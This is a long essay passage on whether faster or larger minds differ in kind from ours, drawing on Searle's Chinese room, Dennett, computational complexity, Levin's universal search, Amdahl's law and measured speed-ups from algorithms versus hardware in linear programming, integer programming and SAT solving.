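Dennett's *Fast Thinking* (1987) cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person performing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to work through one second of that activity, and if they had started at the Big Bang, they would have covered a little over seven minutes by now.

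The notebook would also be very large. *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) puts the brain at 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, which makes at least 10¹⁴ connections. Recording the strength of each connection as one number, with a thousand numbers to a page, would fill a hundred billion pages. A mind far better than ours might need much more of both, or less if its design were more economical.

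*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's distinction between *direct reach*, the tasks a system does well as it is, and *indirect reach*, which includes what it could do by first creating another form of superintelligence. He holds that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. A fast mind that could design and build a better mind could give it the problem instead of imitating it by hand.

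But the fast mind has to be able to design the better mind. Vinge's dog could not do this at any speed, so equal indirect reach depends on something like Egan's threshold and cannot be evidence for it. Equal indirect reach also sets no limit on how long the design takes. If a fast mind needs a million years to design a better one, the two have the same indirect reach but will achieve very different things this century.

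A participant in the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book pointed out another difference between improving a system's speed and improving its quality. More speed shortens every task smoothly, so a machine that runs twice as fast finishes each one in half the time. Better quality can make the time for some tasks drop suddenly while others stay the same. The participant's example was dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the number of lines connecting the groups is within 15 percent of the maximum.

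Such a drop happened with this problem in 1994. If each point is assigned to a group by coin toss, half of the lines on average connect points in different groups, and for years nobody had a fast method that could guarantee much more than half of the best possible number. Then Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees about 88 percent of it on average. This replaced an impractical search with a manageable calculation for anyone who needed 85 percent, but made no difference to anyone who needed only half.

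The example does not refute the claim that minds differ only in speed and memory, because a sudden drop in time is still a difference in time. But like the long sum, it shows that no single speed-up factor can represent a gain in quality.

Speed can also improve quality. Suppose a person makes a mistake on one step in twenty and must get a hundred steps right. If they do each step once, they succeed about 0.6 percent of the time. If they do each step nine times and accept the majority answer, they succeed about 99.7 percent of the time, but the work takes nine times as long. This also answers the objection that people are too careless to imitate a computer by hand, but only if the mistakes are independent. A person who misunderstands a rule will probably apply it wrongly all nine times, and checking the work faster won't help.

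### Where the notebook falls short

Strict Turing completeness requires unlimited storage, which neither humans nor real machines have. Egan's notebook and Deutsch's computers are meant to supply the missing storage. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory easily or without limit. A reader of Egan's interview objected more specifically that grasping complex relationships requires holding many parts in mind at once. Someone who stores a million parts in a notebook still looks at only a few at a time.

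People partly get around the limits of working memory by inventing concepts. Someone who knows the word "prime" can think about a property of numbers without spelling out the definition each time, and someone who has proved a theorem can use it as a single step in later proofs. Better concepts let a small working memory handle larger ideas, so some apparent limits on memory come from lacking the right concepts. But nobody has shown that every idea can be compressed enough to fit in working memory.

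Time is a harder limit to overcome. Deutsch concedes that the age of the universe is too short for us to solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With thirty cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible routes, and checking a billion of them a second would take 140 trillion years, or about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Better methods solve typical thirty-city problems almost at once, but much larger versions can be too hard even for them. Deutsch treats such cases as limits on speed, which fits his claim as he defines it. But for anyone who wants the answer, a problem that would take longer than the age of the universe to solve is practically unsolvable.

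Computer scientists also have a stricter notion of universality, under which one machine must be able to imitate another without needing an impractical amount of extra resources. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer cannot imitate a quantum computer in this sense, because for some problems the extra time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Egan's Amiga is slower than his iMac by a large but roughly constant factor, whereas an ordinary computer may fall further and further behind a quantum one as the problems get bigger. If some minds differed from ours in that way, they would still differ only in speed and memory, but no fixed speed-up would make up the difference.

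The argument from hand calculation also assumes that the person already has the superior mind's program. A universal computer runs any program it is given, while a scientist has to find the program, or at least the idea behind it. In theory, the person could try every possible program, running each for a while before moving on, and would eventually reach the right one, though they would also have to recognise the right answer when it appeared. But there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs that are 300 bits long, and 300 bits is less than forty letters of text.

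Deutsch would say that people do not search like this, because they make creative guesses and criticise them. No doubt they do, but the brain's Turing completeness does not show that human guesses will eventually reach every explanation. Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers depends on that separate conjecture more than Egan's claim about patient readers does, because Egan's aliens tell us what they know.

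### Whether the slow calculator understands

Even someone who had the program, and enough time and paper to work through it, might not understand what the superior mind understands. The philosopher John Searle made a similar problem famous, and his critics made speed part of the dispute.

Searle (1980) introduced the Chinese room thought experiment in *Minds, brains, and programs*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Following the rules, he matches the symbols by shape and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer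 Program?*, answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head. The man then contains the whole system but still knows no Chinese.

Egan's reader with a notebook is in the same position as the man in the room if the reader merely carries out the aliens' thoughts step by step. Hand calculation can match a superior mind's output without giving the person that mind's understanding, and this point doesn't depend on Searle's view of computers. A clerk could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and, after many years, play a brilliant move without any idea why it was good.

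Egan's claim is more plausible if the aliens teach us. One reader commenting on the interview pointed out that Einstein could explain all his ideas, at least to people who were not too stupid to follow. Far more people have understood relativity than could have discovered it. This supports Egan's belief that we could follow a good explanation, but it also suggests that understanding an idea takes far fewer steps than finding it. If so, minds that can learn the same ideas could still differ greatly in their ability to discover them.

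Searle thinks it doesn't matter that the man in the Chinese room is slow, since a slow thinker would still be a thinker. He also argues that using many people instead of one changes nothing, because any calculation done in parallel can be done in sequence. Daniel Dennett disagrees about speed, which he calls "of the essence" for intelligence. He argues that a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex its thoughts.

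Dennett asks us to compare two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower and perhaps built from beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world. If the fast machine needs half a second to react to a thrown ball, the slow one needs nearly six days. Dennett says we may call the fast machine literally a mind while denying that the slow one is. Like Hutter, he thinks speed matters relative to the environment, and he does not think that passing some critical speed produces a mysterious new effect.

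Egan had made an exception for responding to outside events in real time, which Dennett considers much of what intelligence is for. How much speed matters depends on the deadline. Someone catching a ball has half a second, while someone proving a theorem may have decades, so a slow mind could still be a good mathematician. But if Dennett is right, a difference in speed alone can determine whether we would call something a mind.

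Dennett also took seriously the possibility that no electronic computer would ever be fast enough to match the brain. If he ever saw a robot as clever in real time as C-3PO in *Star Wars*, he would bet that an organic brain was controlling it. He admitted that this part of his argument was highly speculative, and some of it is now out of date. Sejnowski had doubted that existing electronic technology could reach 10¹⁵ operations a second at a reasonable cost. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 and were a thousand times faster by 2022. They may still be too slow if the molecules inside each neuron do much of the brain's computing, which Dennett thought possible but unlikely.

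The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland also objected to Searle. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine a critic who tests this by moving a magnet back and forth in a dark room. The room stays dark, so the critic concludes that moving magnets cannot make light. The magnet does produce the right kind of waves, but the critic moves it too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵. At one cycle a second, each wave would be 300,000 kilometres long and far too weak for anyone to see. The critic might insist that frequency is irrelevant because the room already contains everything essential to light on Maxwell's theory. The Churchlands think Searle makes a similar mistake when he relies on how obvious it seems that his room contains no understanding.

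Searle replies that the comparison fails because electromagnetic waves have physical effects of their own, whereas formal symbols can only bring about the next step of a program. He also says that his premise about symbols and meaning is a logical truth and does not depend on how the room looks. If he is right, the magnet example does not refute him, but it still shows that people can badly misjudge a process when they imagine it running at a tiny fraction of its normal speed.

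The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand, and they don't claim that speeding it up would change that. They object only to his argument. But they would presume that a crowd of people thought, despite its slowness, if it faithfully copied a brain's connections. With one person for each neuron and one for each connection, the crowd would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 earths. Dennett would probably refuse to call it a mind, at least in a world that moved at our pace. So even Searle's critics don't agree on whether a mind would still be a mind if it were slowed down.

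The Churchlands also describe how, by the late 1970s, researchers were finding that computer simulations of vision took far longer than real visual systems, even though the computers' signals were much faster. The Churchlands concluded that conventional computers had the wrong design for the job, since a brain sends signals down millions of paths at once. But the brain was probably also ahead in total steps per second. Dennett's essay put it 100,000 times ahead of even the parallel computers of the 1980s. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the limits of serial speed than for the value of a better method.

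### In principle and in a lifetime

The universality claim assumes unlimited time, which no real thinker has. A person calculating by hand at one step per second, eight hours a day, every day for fifty years, would complete about 530 million steps. Using Sejnowski's estimate, that would cover about half a millionth of a second of one brain's activity. At ten million times human speed, a lifetime of this work would cover about five seconds. If all eight billion people now alive calculated without sleep for a century, and could divide the work perfectly, they would cover about seven hours.

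To catch up with a superior mind, a person can realistically hope to learn concepts that make the steps fewer, as students of mathematics already do. Imitating that mind's steps will not be enough. In the third century BC, Archimedes needed a separate, ingenious argument for each kind of curved area he measured. Today a student learns calculus within a school year and can use one method for many of them. The student probably has no better brain than Archimedes but can reach many results that he could not have reached in a lifetime, because other people spent about 1,900 years finding the method.

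Two minds may be able to solve the same problems in principle, yet one may finish in an afternoon what the other could not finish before the sun burns out. Aaronson thinks such a gap can be large enough to count as a difference in kind. Whether more speed closes the gap depends on how many steps the task takes. A millionfold speed-up raises a working lifetime from about 5 × 10⁸ steps to 5 × 10¹⁴, which is easily enough for a long sum. But trying every route through thirty cities, at one route a step, would still take more than eight quadrillion such lifetimes.

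## What a speed-up buys, by the mathematics of computation

How much a faster mind gains depends on the method it uses. A method's *growth rate* is how the number of steps rises with the size of the problem, n. Finding a name in an unsorted list of n names can mean checking up to n names. Comparing each of n guests at a party with every other takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to n². Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ trials, so each extra switch doubles the number of trials.

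The table shows how much larger a problem each method can handle in the same time after a speed-up.

| Steps the method needs | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster | 10¹² times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | size × 1,000 | size × 1,000,000 | size × 10¹² |
| n² | size × 32 | size × 1,000 | size × 1,000,000 |
| n³ | size × 10 | size × 100 | size × 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | size + 10 | size + 20 | size + 40 |

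For n², a millionfold speed-up allows a million times as many steps, and (1,000n)² is a million times n², so the size grows a thousandfold. For 2ⁿ, suppose someone can just finish a problem of size n in a day. At S times the speed, they can take S × 2ⁿ steps in a day. Since S equals 2 raised to the power log₂ S, and multiplying powers of two adds their exponents,

S × 2ⁿ = 2^(n + log₂ S)

and the new size is n + log₂ S. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a thousandfold speed-up adds about 10 and a millionfold speed-up about 20, whether n was 30 or 3,000. Some methods gain even less. Someone who can just manage to check every route through thirty cities could, at a million times the speed, check every route through 34.

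Pinker called a thousandfold speed-up a rounding error in the search for scientific theories, and the bottom row supports him if the searcher tries theories one by one. Here n is the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify a theory, and the speed-up allows ten more choices, little more than one letter of text. Going from theories of 40 choices to theories of 80 would take a roughly trillionfold speed-up.

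Better hardware can do little to change this. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), lecture notes by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, considers a computer that uses all the light of the sun. The sun emits about 2¹⁵² photons a second, so at one trial per photon the machine could test every theory of 152 choices in a second. A computer made from much of the known universe would reach its limit at about 304 choices.

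But the 2ⁿ comes from the searcher's method, and with a better method the number of steps can grow much more slowly. At n = 10, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps and one that needs n³ are about equal, at 1,024 and 1,000. At n = 100, they need about 10³⁰ and 10⁶ steps, so switching to the n³ method saves as much time as running the 2ⁿ method about 10²⁴ times faster. Pinker is therefore right that speed cannot make up for a blind search.

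### When a gap in time becomes a gap in kind

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, thinks that once philosophers know a machine can solve a problem, they can leave it to engineers whether the solution takes 10 seconds or 20, but not whether it takes 10 seconds or a number of seconds ten billion digits long. He treats gaps that large as differences in kind, and compares them to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

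Aaronson draws his line between polynomial growth (n, n², n³ or any other fixed power) and exponential growth. A fixed speed-up, however large, never moves a method across that line. He calls it a "middle ground" between two less useful distinctions. The distinction between n steps and 2n is too sensitive to the details of technology, and the one between a finite and an infinite number of steps is too coarse, because it ignores the difference between finding a solution and checking one.

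Aaronson admits that the line between polynomial and exponential can mislead. On a problem of size n, a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as exponential, and one that takes n to the power 10,000 counts as polynomial. Yet a millionfold speed-up adds about 1.4 billion to the problem size the first method can handle, and raises the size the second can handle by about 0.14 percent. He replies that such methods rarely turn up in practice.

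Other growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. The fastest known method for splitting a large number into its prime factors is slower than any polynomial method but much faster than a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. Researchers used it to factor a 250-digit number in 2020. By the usual estimate of its running time, a millionfold speed-up would let it factor numbers of roughly 420 digits. The same speed-up would take schoolbook multiplication from 250 digits to 250,000.

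Aaronson's best example for comparing minds is the problem of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. A person sees at once, by counting, that this is impossible. A program that places pigeons one by one and backtracks when it gets stuck has to try every arrangement. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, there are 3.6 million arrangements, and a program a million times faster could handle only about 15 holes in the same time. Mathematicians have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time on this problem. A person doesn't need to check the arrangements because they have the concept of number.

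A programmer can teach a computer to count, so the example does not show that people have a power computers lack. Aaronson sees no reason to think that people can solve the hardest search problems efficiently, and notes that factoring is hard for people too. Anyone who credits humans with a special ability to see higher-level patterns would have to say what those patterns are and why no efficient program could find them.

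Aaronson also describes a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. If no conversation exceeds 10²⁰ bits, the table is finite, though far too large for the observable universe. Some of Searle's critics argue that a compact program with the same replies would have to contain abstract concepts and an ability to learn, because nothing else would explain its small size. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to conclude that efficiency decides which machines are conscious. Even without that conclusion, the critics' argument is useful because it describes how methods such as abstraction and learning could let a mind of limited size give replies that would otherwise require the table.

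A growth rate describes a known method, and someone may find a better one. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) recalls a seminar where the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged his colleagues over the universal belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, and later improvements brought the growth close to n.

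The most famous open question of this kind is whether P equals NP, meaning whether there is a polynomial method for finding a problem's solutions whenever there is one for checking them. Kurt Gödel raised a version of it in 1956, when he pointed out that there might be a much better way to find a proof than trying every candidate. For a proof of 1,000 symbols, trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates would take longer than the stars will last. Nearly all specialists assume that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

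The answer is known for a few problems. Any method that can work out the winner from every chess position, on boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, so a new idea helps no more than a fast processor does. *Fundamentals of Computing* also describes the opposite extreme. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for certain artificial problems, given any program, another exists that needs only about the logarithm of its number of steps, so there is always a better method.

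### Why the worst case can mislead

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued against a runaway increase in machine intelligence. He reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises faster than the mind's intelligence, each improvement makes the next one harder. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen lists the assumptions behind arguments like Naam's. Most tasks that matter must be of the hard kind, and the best thinker must manage only slightly larger versions of them than its rivals. Those larger versions must also bring only slightly larger rewards, which must never build up. Branwen thinks each assumption is doubtful or false.

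Most results about hard problems concern the worst case and methods that give the exact answer every time, a point also made in *10 quick takes about AGI*, a later online post. Real problems are often easier, as the travelling salesman problem shows. Checking every route through thirty cities would take far too long, but Branwen reports that researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length.

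People can also restate a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that navigates less well than a human worker can follow barcodes on the floor. Chess generalized to boards of any size provably takes exponential time to solve, but computers beat every human at the ordinary game because winning does not require a perfect analysis of every position.

Branwen's argument is a strong reply to the claim that growth rates put a low ceiling on intelligence. It is a much weaker defence of speed, because approximating, specialising and restating the problem are changes of method rather than increases in speed. If someone finds the shortest route by checking every one, a millionfold speed-up raises the number of cities they can handle from 30 to 34, while better methods have handled 85,900. His case for speed itself rests on faster implementations, extra hardware and his argument that small advantages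 can matter a great deal.

Competition gives the clearest examples of that argument. If a chess position offers about 35 moves, a millionfold speed-up extends an exhaustive search by fewer than four single moves. That could still decide most games against an otherwise equal opponent. Branwen compares the chess program Komodo's 2016 rating with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating. The ratings imply that Komodo would score about 94 percent against him in single games, and Branwen calculates that it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

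Some problems are hard in typical cases too. Much of the cryptography on the internet depends on the difficulty of factoring numbers that ordinary software picks at random. Branwen answers that spies usually avoid having to solve the mathematical problem by stealing keys or tampering with machines, which is another way of changing the problem. Approximation is also limited. For the earlier problem of dividing a network into two groups, Johan Håstad showed that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than about 94 percent of the maximum unless P equals NP.

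### Buying a method with speed

Levin found a general way to turn speed into new methods, and published it in 1973. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains the idea by starting with two methods for the same problem. If nobody knows which is faster, a computer can run both side by side at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the better method would alone. Levin's *universal search* does the same with every possible program:

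1. Write programs as strings of bits, in a code where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Give each program of L bits a share of 2⁻ᴸ of the running time. The code guarantees that the shares never add up to more than the whole.
3. Check each answer that a program produces.
4. Stop at the first answer that passes.

An ordinary computer can do this in rounds, doubling the total time in each round and leaving out programs too long to get even one step. A program with a share of 2⁻ᴸ runs 2ᴸ times slower than it would alone. Even if nobody knows the program in advance, the total time is at most 2ᴸ times the sum of the program's own running time and the time to check its answer (Hutter 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*).

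Suppose a program looks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to a trillion by searching only through formulas. The eight symbols n, 1, 2, +, −, ×, ÷ and an end mark are enough to write them. If each operation comes after the numbers it applies to, the pairing formula is "n n 1 + × 2 ÷" followed by the end mark, which is eight symbols of three bits each, or 24 bits. If we allow 60 steps to use the formula and 60 more to test it on a few short sums, the search takes at most 120 × 2²⁴ steps, or about two billion.

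A person who takes one step a second would need about 64 years for this search and 31,700 years to add the numbers one by one. Someone a million times faster would need 34 minutes for the search and 11.6 days for the addition. So a fast mind without the formula should look for one, even by blind search, if the sum has more than about two billion terms. Once it has the formula, the next sum takes only 60 steps. The mind would still want a proof, because a wrong formula can pass a few tests.

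The time required rises quickly with the length of the method. The next table assumes that using the method and checking its answer take one second at ordinary speed.

| Length of the method | Cost factor, 2ᴸ | Search at ordinary speed | Search a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁶ | 12 days | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 10¹² | 35,000 years | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 10¹⁸ | 37 billion years | 37,000 years |
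| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A speed-up of S offsets the slowdown from searching for about log₂ S bits of method, so a millionfold speed-up offsets 20 bits, or two and a half letters of text. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), this slowdown is what limits the search in practice. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, stresses that the slowdown does not grow with problem size. It recommends searching a restricted set of programs, as in the formula example, where the slowdown can be small.

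Levin doubts that the factor has to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so he thinks brains must have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing built in. But he says every wasted bit doubles the time. If the language for the long sum had sixteen symbols instead of eight, each symbol would take four bits and the formula 32. The search would then take 256 times as long, so the fast mind would need six days instead of 34 minutes. Levin suspects, though he calls it just a feeling, that brains have a compact language, because people largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome.

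*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post, gives a more pessimistic account of a related search. It suggests that programs for general intelligence may be so complex that finding one is intractable, and that evolution succeeded by luck. Wherever evolution failed, nobody would exist to ask the question. This could explain how brains arose against the odds, but not why they later proved theorems that no ancestor needed, which is the evidence Levin relies on.

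A search takes far less computation if it can find a method in parts. If a 100-bit method consists of five 20-bit parts, and the searcher can check each part separately, the factor multiplying the search time falls from about 10³⁰ to about five million. Aaronson similarly compares evolution with a tornado that assembles an aircraft from scrap. The number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts, while simulated evolution often finds good designs in a polynomial number of steps. Practical versions of Levin's search reuse solutions to easier problems for the same reason. How much a fast mind can discover therefore depends on whether it can recognise that part of an idea is useful before it has found the rest.

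Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asks whether a universal search could be slower than the program it finds by a factor only polynomial in that program's length, L. If the factor were L³, finding and running a 100-bit method would take only a million times as long as running it directly. But any puzzle's answer can be printed by a program only slightly longer than the answer itself. A search with polynomial slowdown would find that program in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. Anyone who thinks that P and NP differ should therefore expect blind search to remain slow.

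Hutter's algorithm also searches through proofs that programs are correct and fast. On large enough problems, it takes only about five times as long as the best program with such proofs. It replaces Levin's multiplying factor with a fixed amount of added time, which stays the same however large the problem is. But this added time grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Hutter calls the resulting numbers tremendous.

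Levin's search also needs a quick way to check answers. Formulas and proofs are quick to check, but testing a theory in physics may require waiting years for an experiment.

### Faster thought and more thought

Universal search could use many processors as easily as one fast one, because different programs can run on different machines. Sorting can also be divided among processors. With enough of them, sorting n items takes a number of rounds proportional to log n, much as the crowd adding in pairs needed 40 rounds to add a trillion numbers.

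Other tasks have to be done one step at a time. In 1999 Ronald Rivest of MIT published a puzzle that asks for the result of about 80 trillion squarings, each applied to the remainder left by the one before. He expected it to last 35 years, but a Belgian programmer, Bernard Fabrot, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. A faster processor would have shortened the work, but a thousand processors like his would hardly have helped, because the squarings must be done in order. A better method would also have shortened it. Rivest knew the two prime numbers behind the puzzle, which gave him a shortcut of a few thousand steps.

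Nobody has proved that chains like this are unavoidable. A standard test case is the task of finding the final output of a network of logic gates, where each gate's output depends on earlier gates. If someone could split this task up to finish it in only a few rounds, every problem with a polynomial method could also be solved in a few rounds. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but a clever method may still break up a particular chain.

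Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the number of events that can follow one another "serial causal depth". If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. A 2013 processor could perform about 10¹⁴ simple operations in a day. One operation does much less than one remark, but the comparison shows how many sequential steps a computer can fit into a short time.

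In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that does not speed up limits the gain for the whole. If a fraction p of the time speeds up by a factor of s, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the nine years to just over three days, but the year of waiting remains. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, and no increase in thinking speed can bring it to 10.

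| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| a half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| a tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| a hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| none | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The calculation assumes that the fast thinker needs the same experiments as before. If extra thought halved the time spent waiting for experiments, someone thinking a thousand times faster would finish the original ten years of work almost 20 times faster. Thinking a million times faster but still running every experiment would give a much smaller gain.

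The share of research time spent waiting varies by field. Yudkowsky puts theoretical mathematics at one end, since it depends almost entirely on thought. At the other end he puts particle physics and astronomy, where doubling astronomers' thinking speed would not give them more telescope time. He observes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that instruments don't limit their work at today's thinking speeds. Researchers who thought a thousand times faster would find almost any instrument slow. Yudkowsky expects that they would invest in faster instruments, but grants that building these takes time.

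He also compares faster thought with more people, and judges that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. Intel did not bring out new chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers, presumably because each generation builds on the one before. He adds, as an impression rather than a measurement, that science did not progress much more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously.

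His example from chess is a 1999 game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, who chose their moves by vote. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team had perhaps ten thousand times as many brain connections as Kasparov and played far better than any of its members could have alone, but he won after 62 moves. Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence.

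Despite this case for serial thought, Yudkowsky doubted in 2013 that faster hardware would be a key factor once machines began to improve themselves. He expected better algorithms to matter more, partly because they can reduce the number of steps that must happen in sequence.

Adding more scientists brings poor returns, and the two possible explanations have different consequences for machines. One is that discoveries have to build on one another. In that case, a thousand copies of a good scientist would add little, while one scientist thinking a thousand times faster would achieve a great deal until she had to wait for experiments. The other is that people cannot copy one another's skills and they spend years defending old opinions. Minds without those limits could then gain much more from working in large numbers. Yudkowsky favours the second explanation, though he says the sociology of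 science is not his field.

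## Old programs on new machines, new programs on old ones

Over the past few decades, faster machines and better programs have together cut the time needed to solve some problems by a factor of millions. Researchers can separate the two gains by running an old program on a new machine and a new program on an old machine, both on the same problems.

Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours with the old program on the old machine. The new machine alone cuts this to 10 hours, a hundredfold gain, and the new program alone cuts it to 50 hours, a twentyfold gain. If neither affects the other, the gains multiply to 2,000, and the new program on the new machine should take half an hour. *Big Problems With Big Iron* (2011), a post on a computer science blog, gives multiplication as the general rule. Running the new program on the new machine tests the rule. If the job takes one minute instead of thirty, the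 new program benefits more from the new machine than the old program did, and no single figure describes the new program's contribution, because it depends on the machine.

### From 82 years to one minute

The best-known figures come from *linear programming*, a technique for finding the best plan when costs and limits are simple sums, such as how much of each product a factory should make with limited labour and materials. The German mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it could be solved in about a minute, 43 million times faster. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

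The numbers are consistent, since 82 years contain about 43 million minutes. The 82 years must be an estimate, because no one could have run the job for that long. By the same figures, the 1988 method would have taken about 30 days on a 2003 machine, and the 2003 method about 17 hours on a 1988 machine.

Splitting the credit between machines and algorithms by the time each saved doesn't work, because the result depends on which change comes first. The faster machine removes 99.9 percent of the 82 years if it comes first, leaving almost nothing for the algorithm to save, while the algorithm removes 99.998 percent if it comes first. Counting doublings of speed avoids this problem, because each change contributes the same number of doublings in either order. The machines contributed about 10 doublings and the algorithms about 15.4, so the algorithms account for 61 percent of the gain.

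Some of that 61 percent may be due to better machines. *Algorithms vs Moore's Law* (2015) points out that much of the speed-up of the previous thirty years depended on better memory rather than on processors. If Grötschel's 43,000 is what was left after he allowed only for processor speed, it could include gains from memory.

In 2010 a council of scientists that advises the US president used Grötschel's example to support the much broader claim that in many areas gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from processor speed. Sherry and Thompson (2021) object in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that linear programming is a single example and may not be typical.

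Robert Bixby, who helped found the companies behind the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, took a more direct approach, comparing successive versions of the software on the same hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports his finding that CPLEX became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces his chart of the gains in integer programming from 1990 to 2019, which also excludes gains from faster hardware.

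*Integer programming* adds the rule that some quantities must be whole numbers, since an airline can't assign 3.4 aircraft to a route. A solver usually starts by ignoring the rule and solving the easier linear problem. If the answer is 3.4 aircraft, it splits the problem into one case with at most 3 and another with at least 4, and does the same for other fractions. The number of cases can double with each round of splitting, so a good solver needs ways to reduce them. It adds limits, called cutting planes, that exclude fractional answers but no whole-number ones, and it drops any case that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

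*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites an estimate that such improvements made integer programming 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 on unchanged hardware, doubling its speed about every 15 months. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have become about 4,000 times faster over the same period. The improvements included better cutting planes, better rules for splitting, simplification of the problem before the search, and faster linear programming inside each case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) concludes that no single technique explains the progress. A large gain from method can therefore come from hundreds of modest ideas rather than a single one like the pairing formula for the long sum.

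Gurobi's chief executive designed one widely used benchmark of this kind and did the analysis himself. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, note that he had an incentive to show large gains. But they also think his estimate is conservative, because the test cut off runs at a maximum time, which made the slow early versions look faster than they were.

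Later gains were smaller. Ho and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from 2020.

| Problem | Period | Gain from machines | Gain from methods | Methods' share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's linear model | 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 61% |
| Linear programming, Koch | about 2001–2020 | 20 | 9 | 42% |
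| Integer programming, Koch | about 2001–2020 | 20 | 50 | 57% |

On linear programs, then, the machines contributed more than the methods after 2001, although the machines were also improving much more slowly than before. The averages probably understate the improvement. The problems that gained most are the hardest to include in an average, because nobody can calculate an exact speed-up for a problem that the old solver never finished. For 62 percent of the problems in a recent benchmark, the solving time fell from more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds.

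### A contest between two teams

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new SAT solvers on old and new machines, in all four combinations. *Satisfiability*, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any setting of a formula's yes-or-no variables makes the formula true. Their hardware team was three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 machine, and their software team was three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 machine with a Pentium III processor. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems each group of solvers finished.

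| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

The software team won 94 to 80. If each team gets credit for every problem that at least one of its solvers finished, both teams score 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

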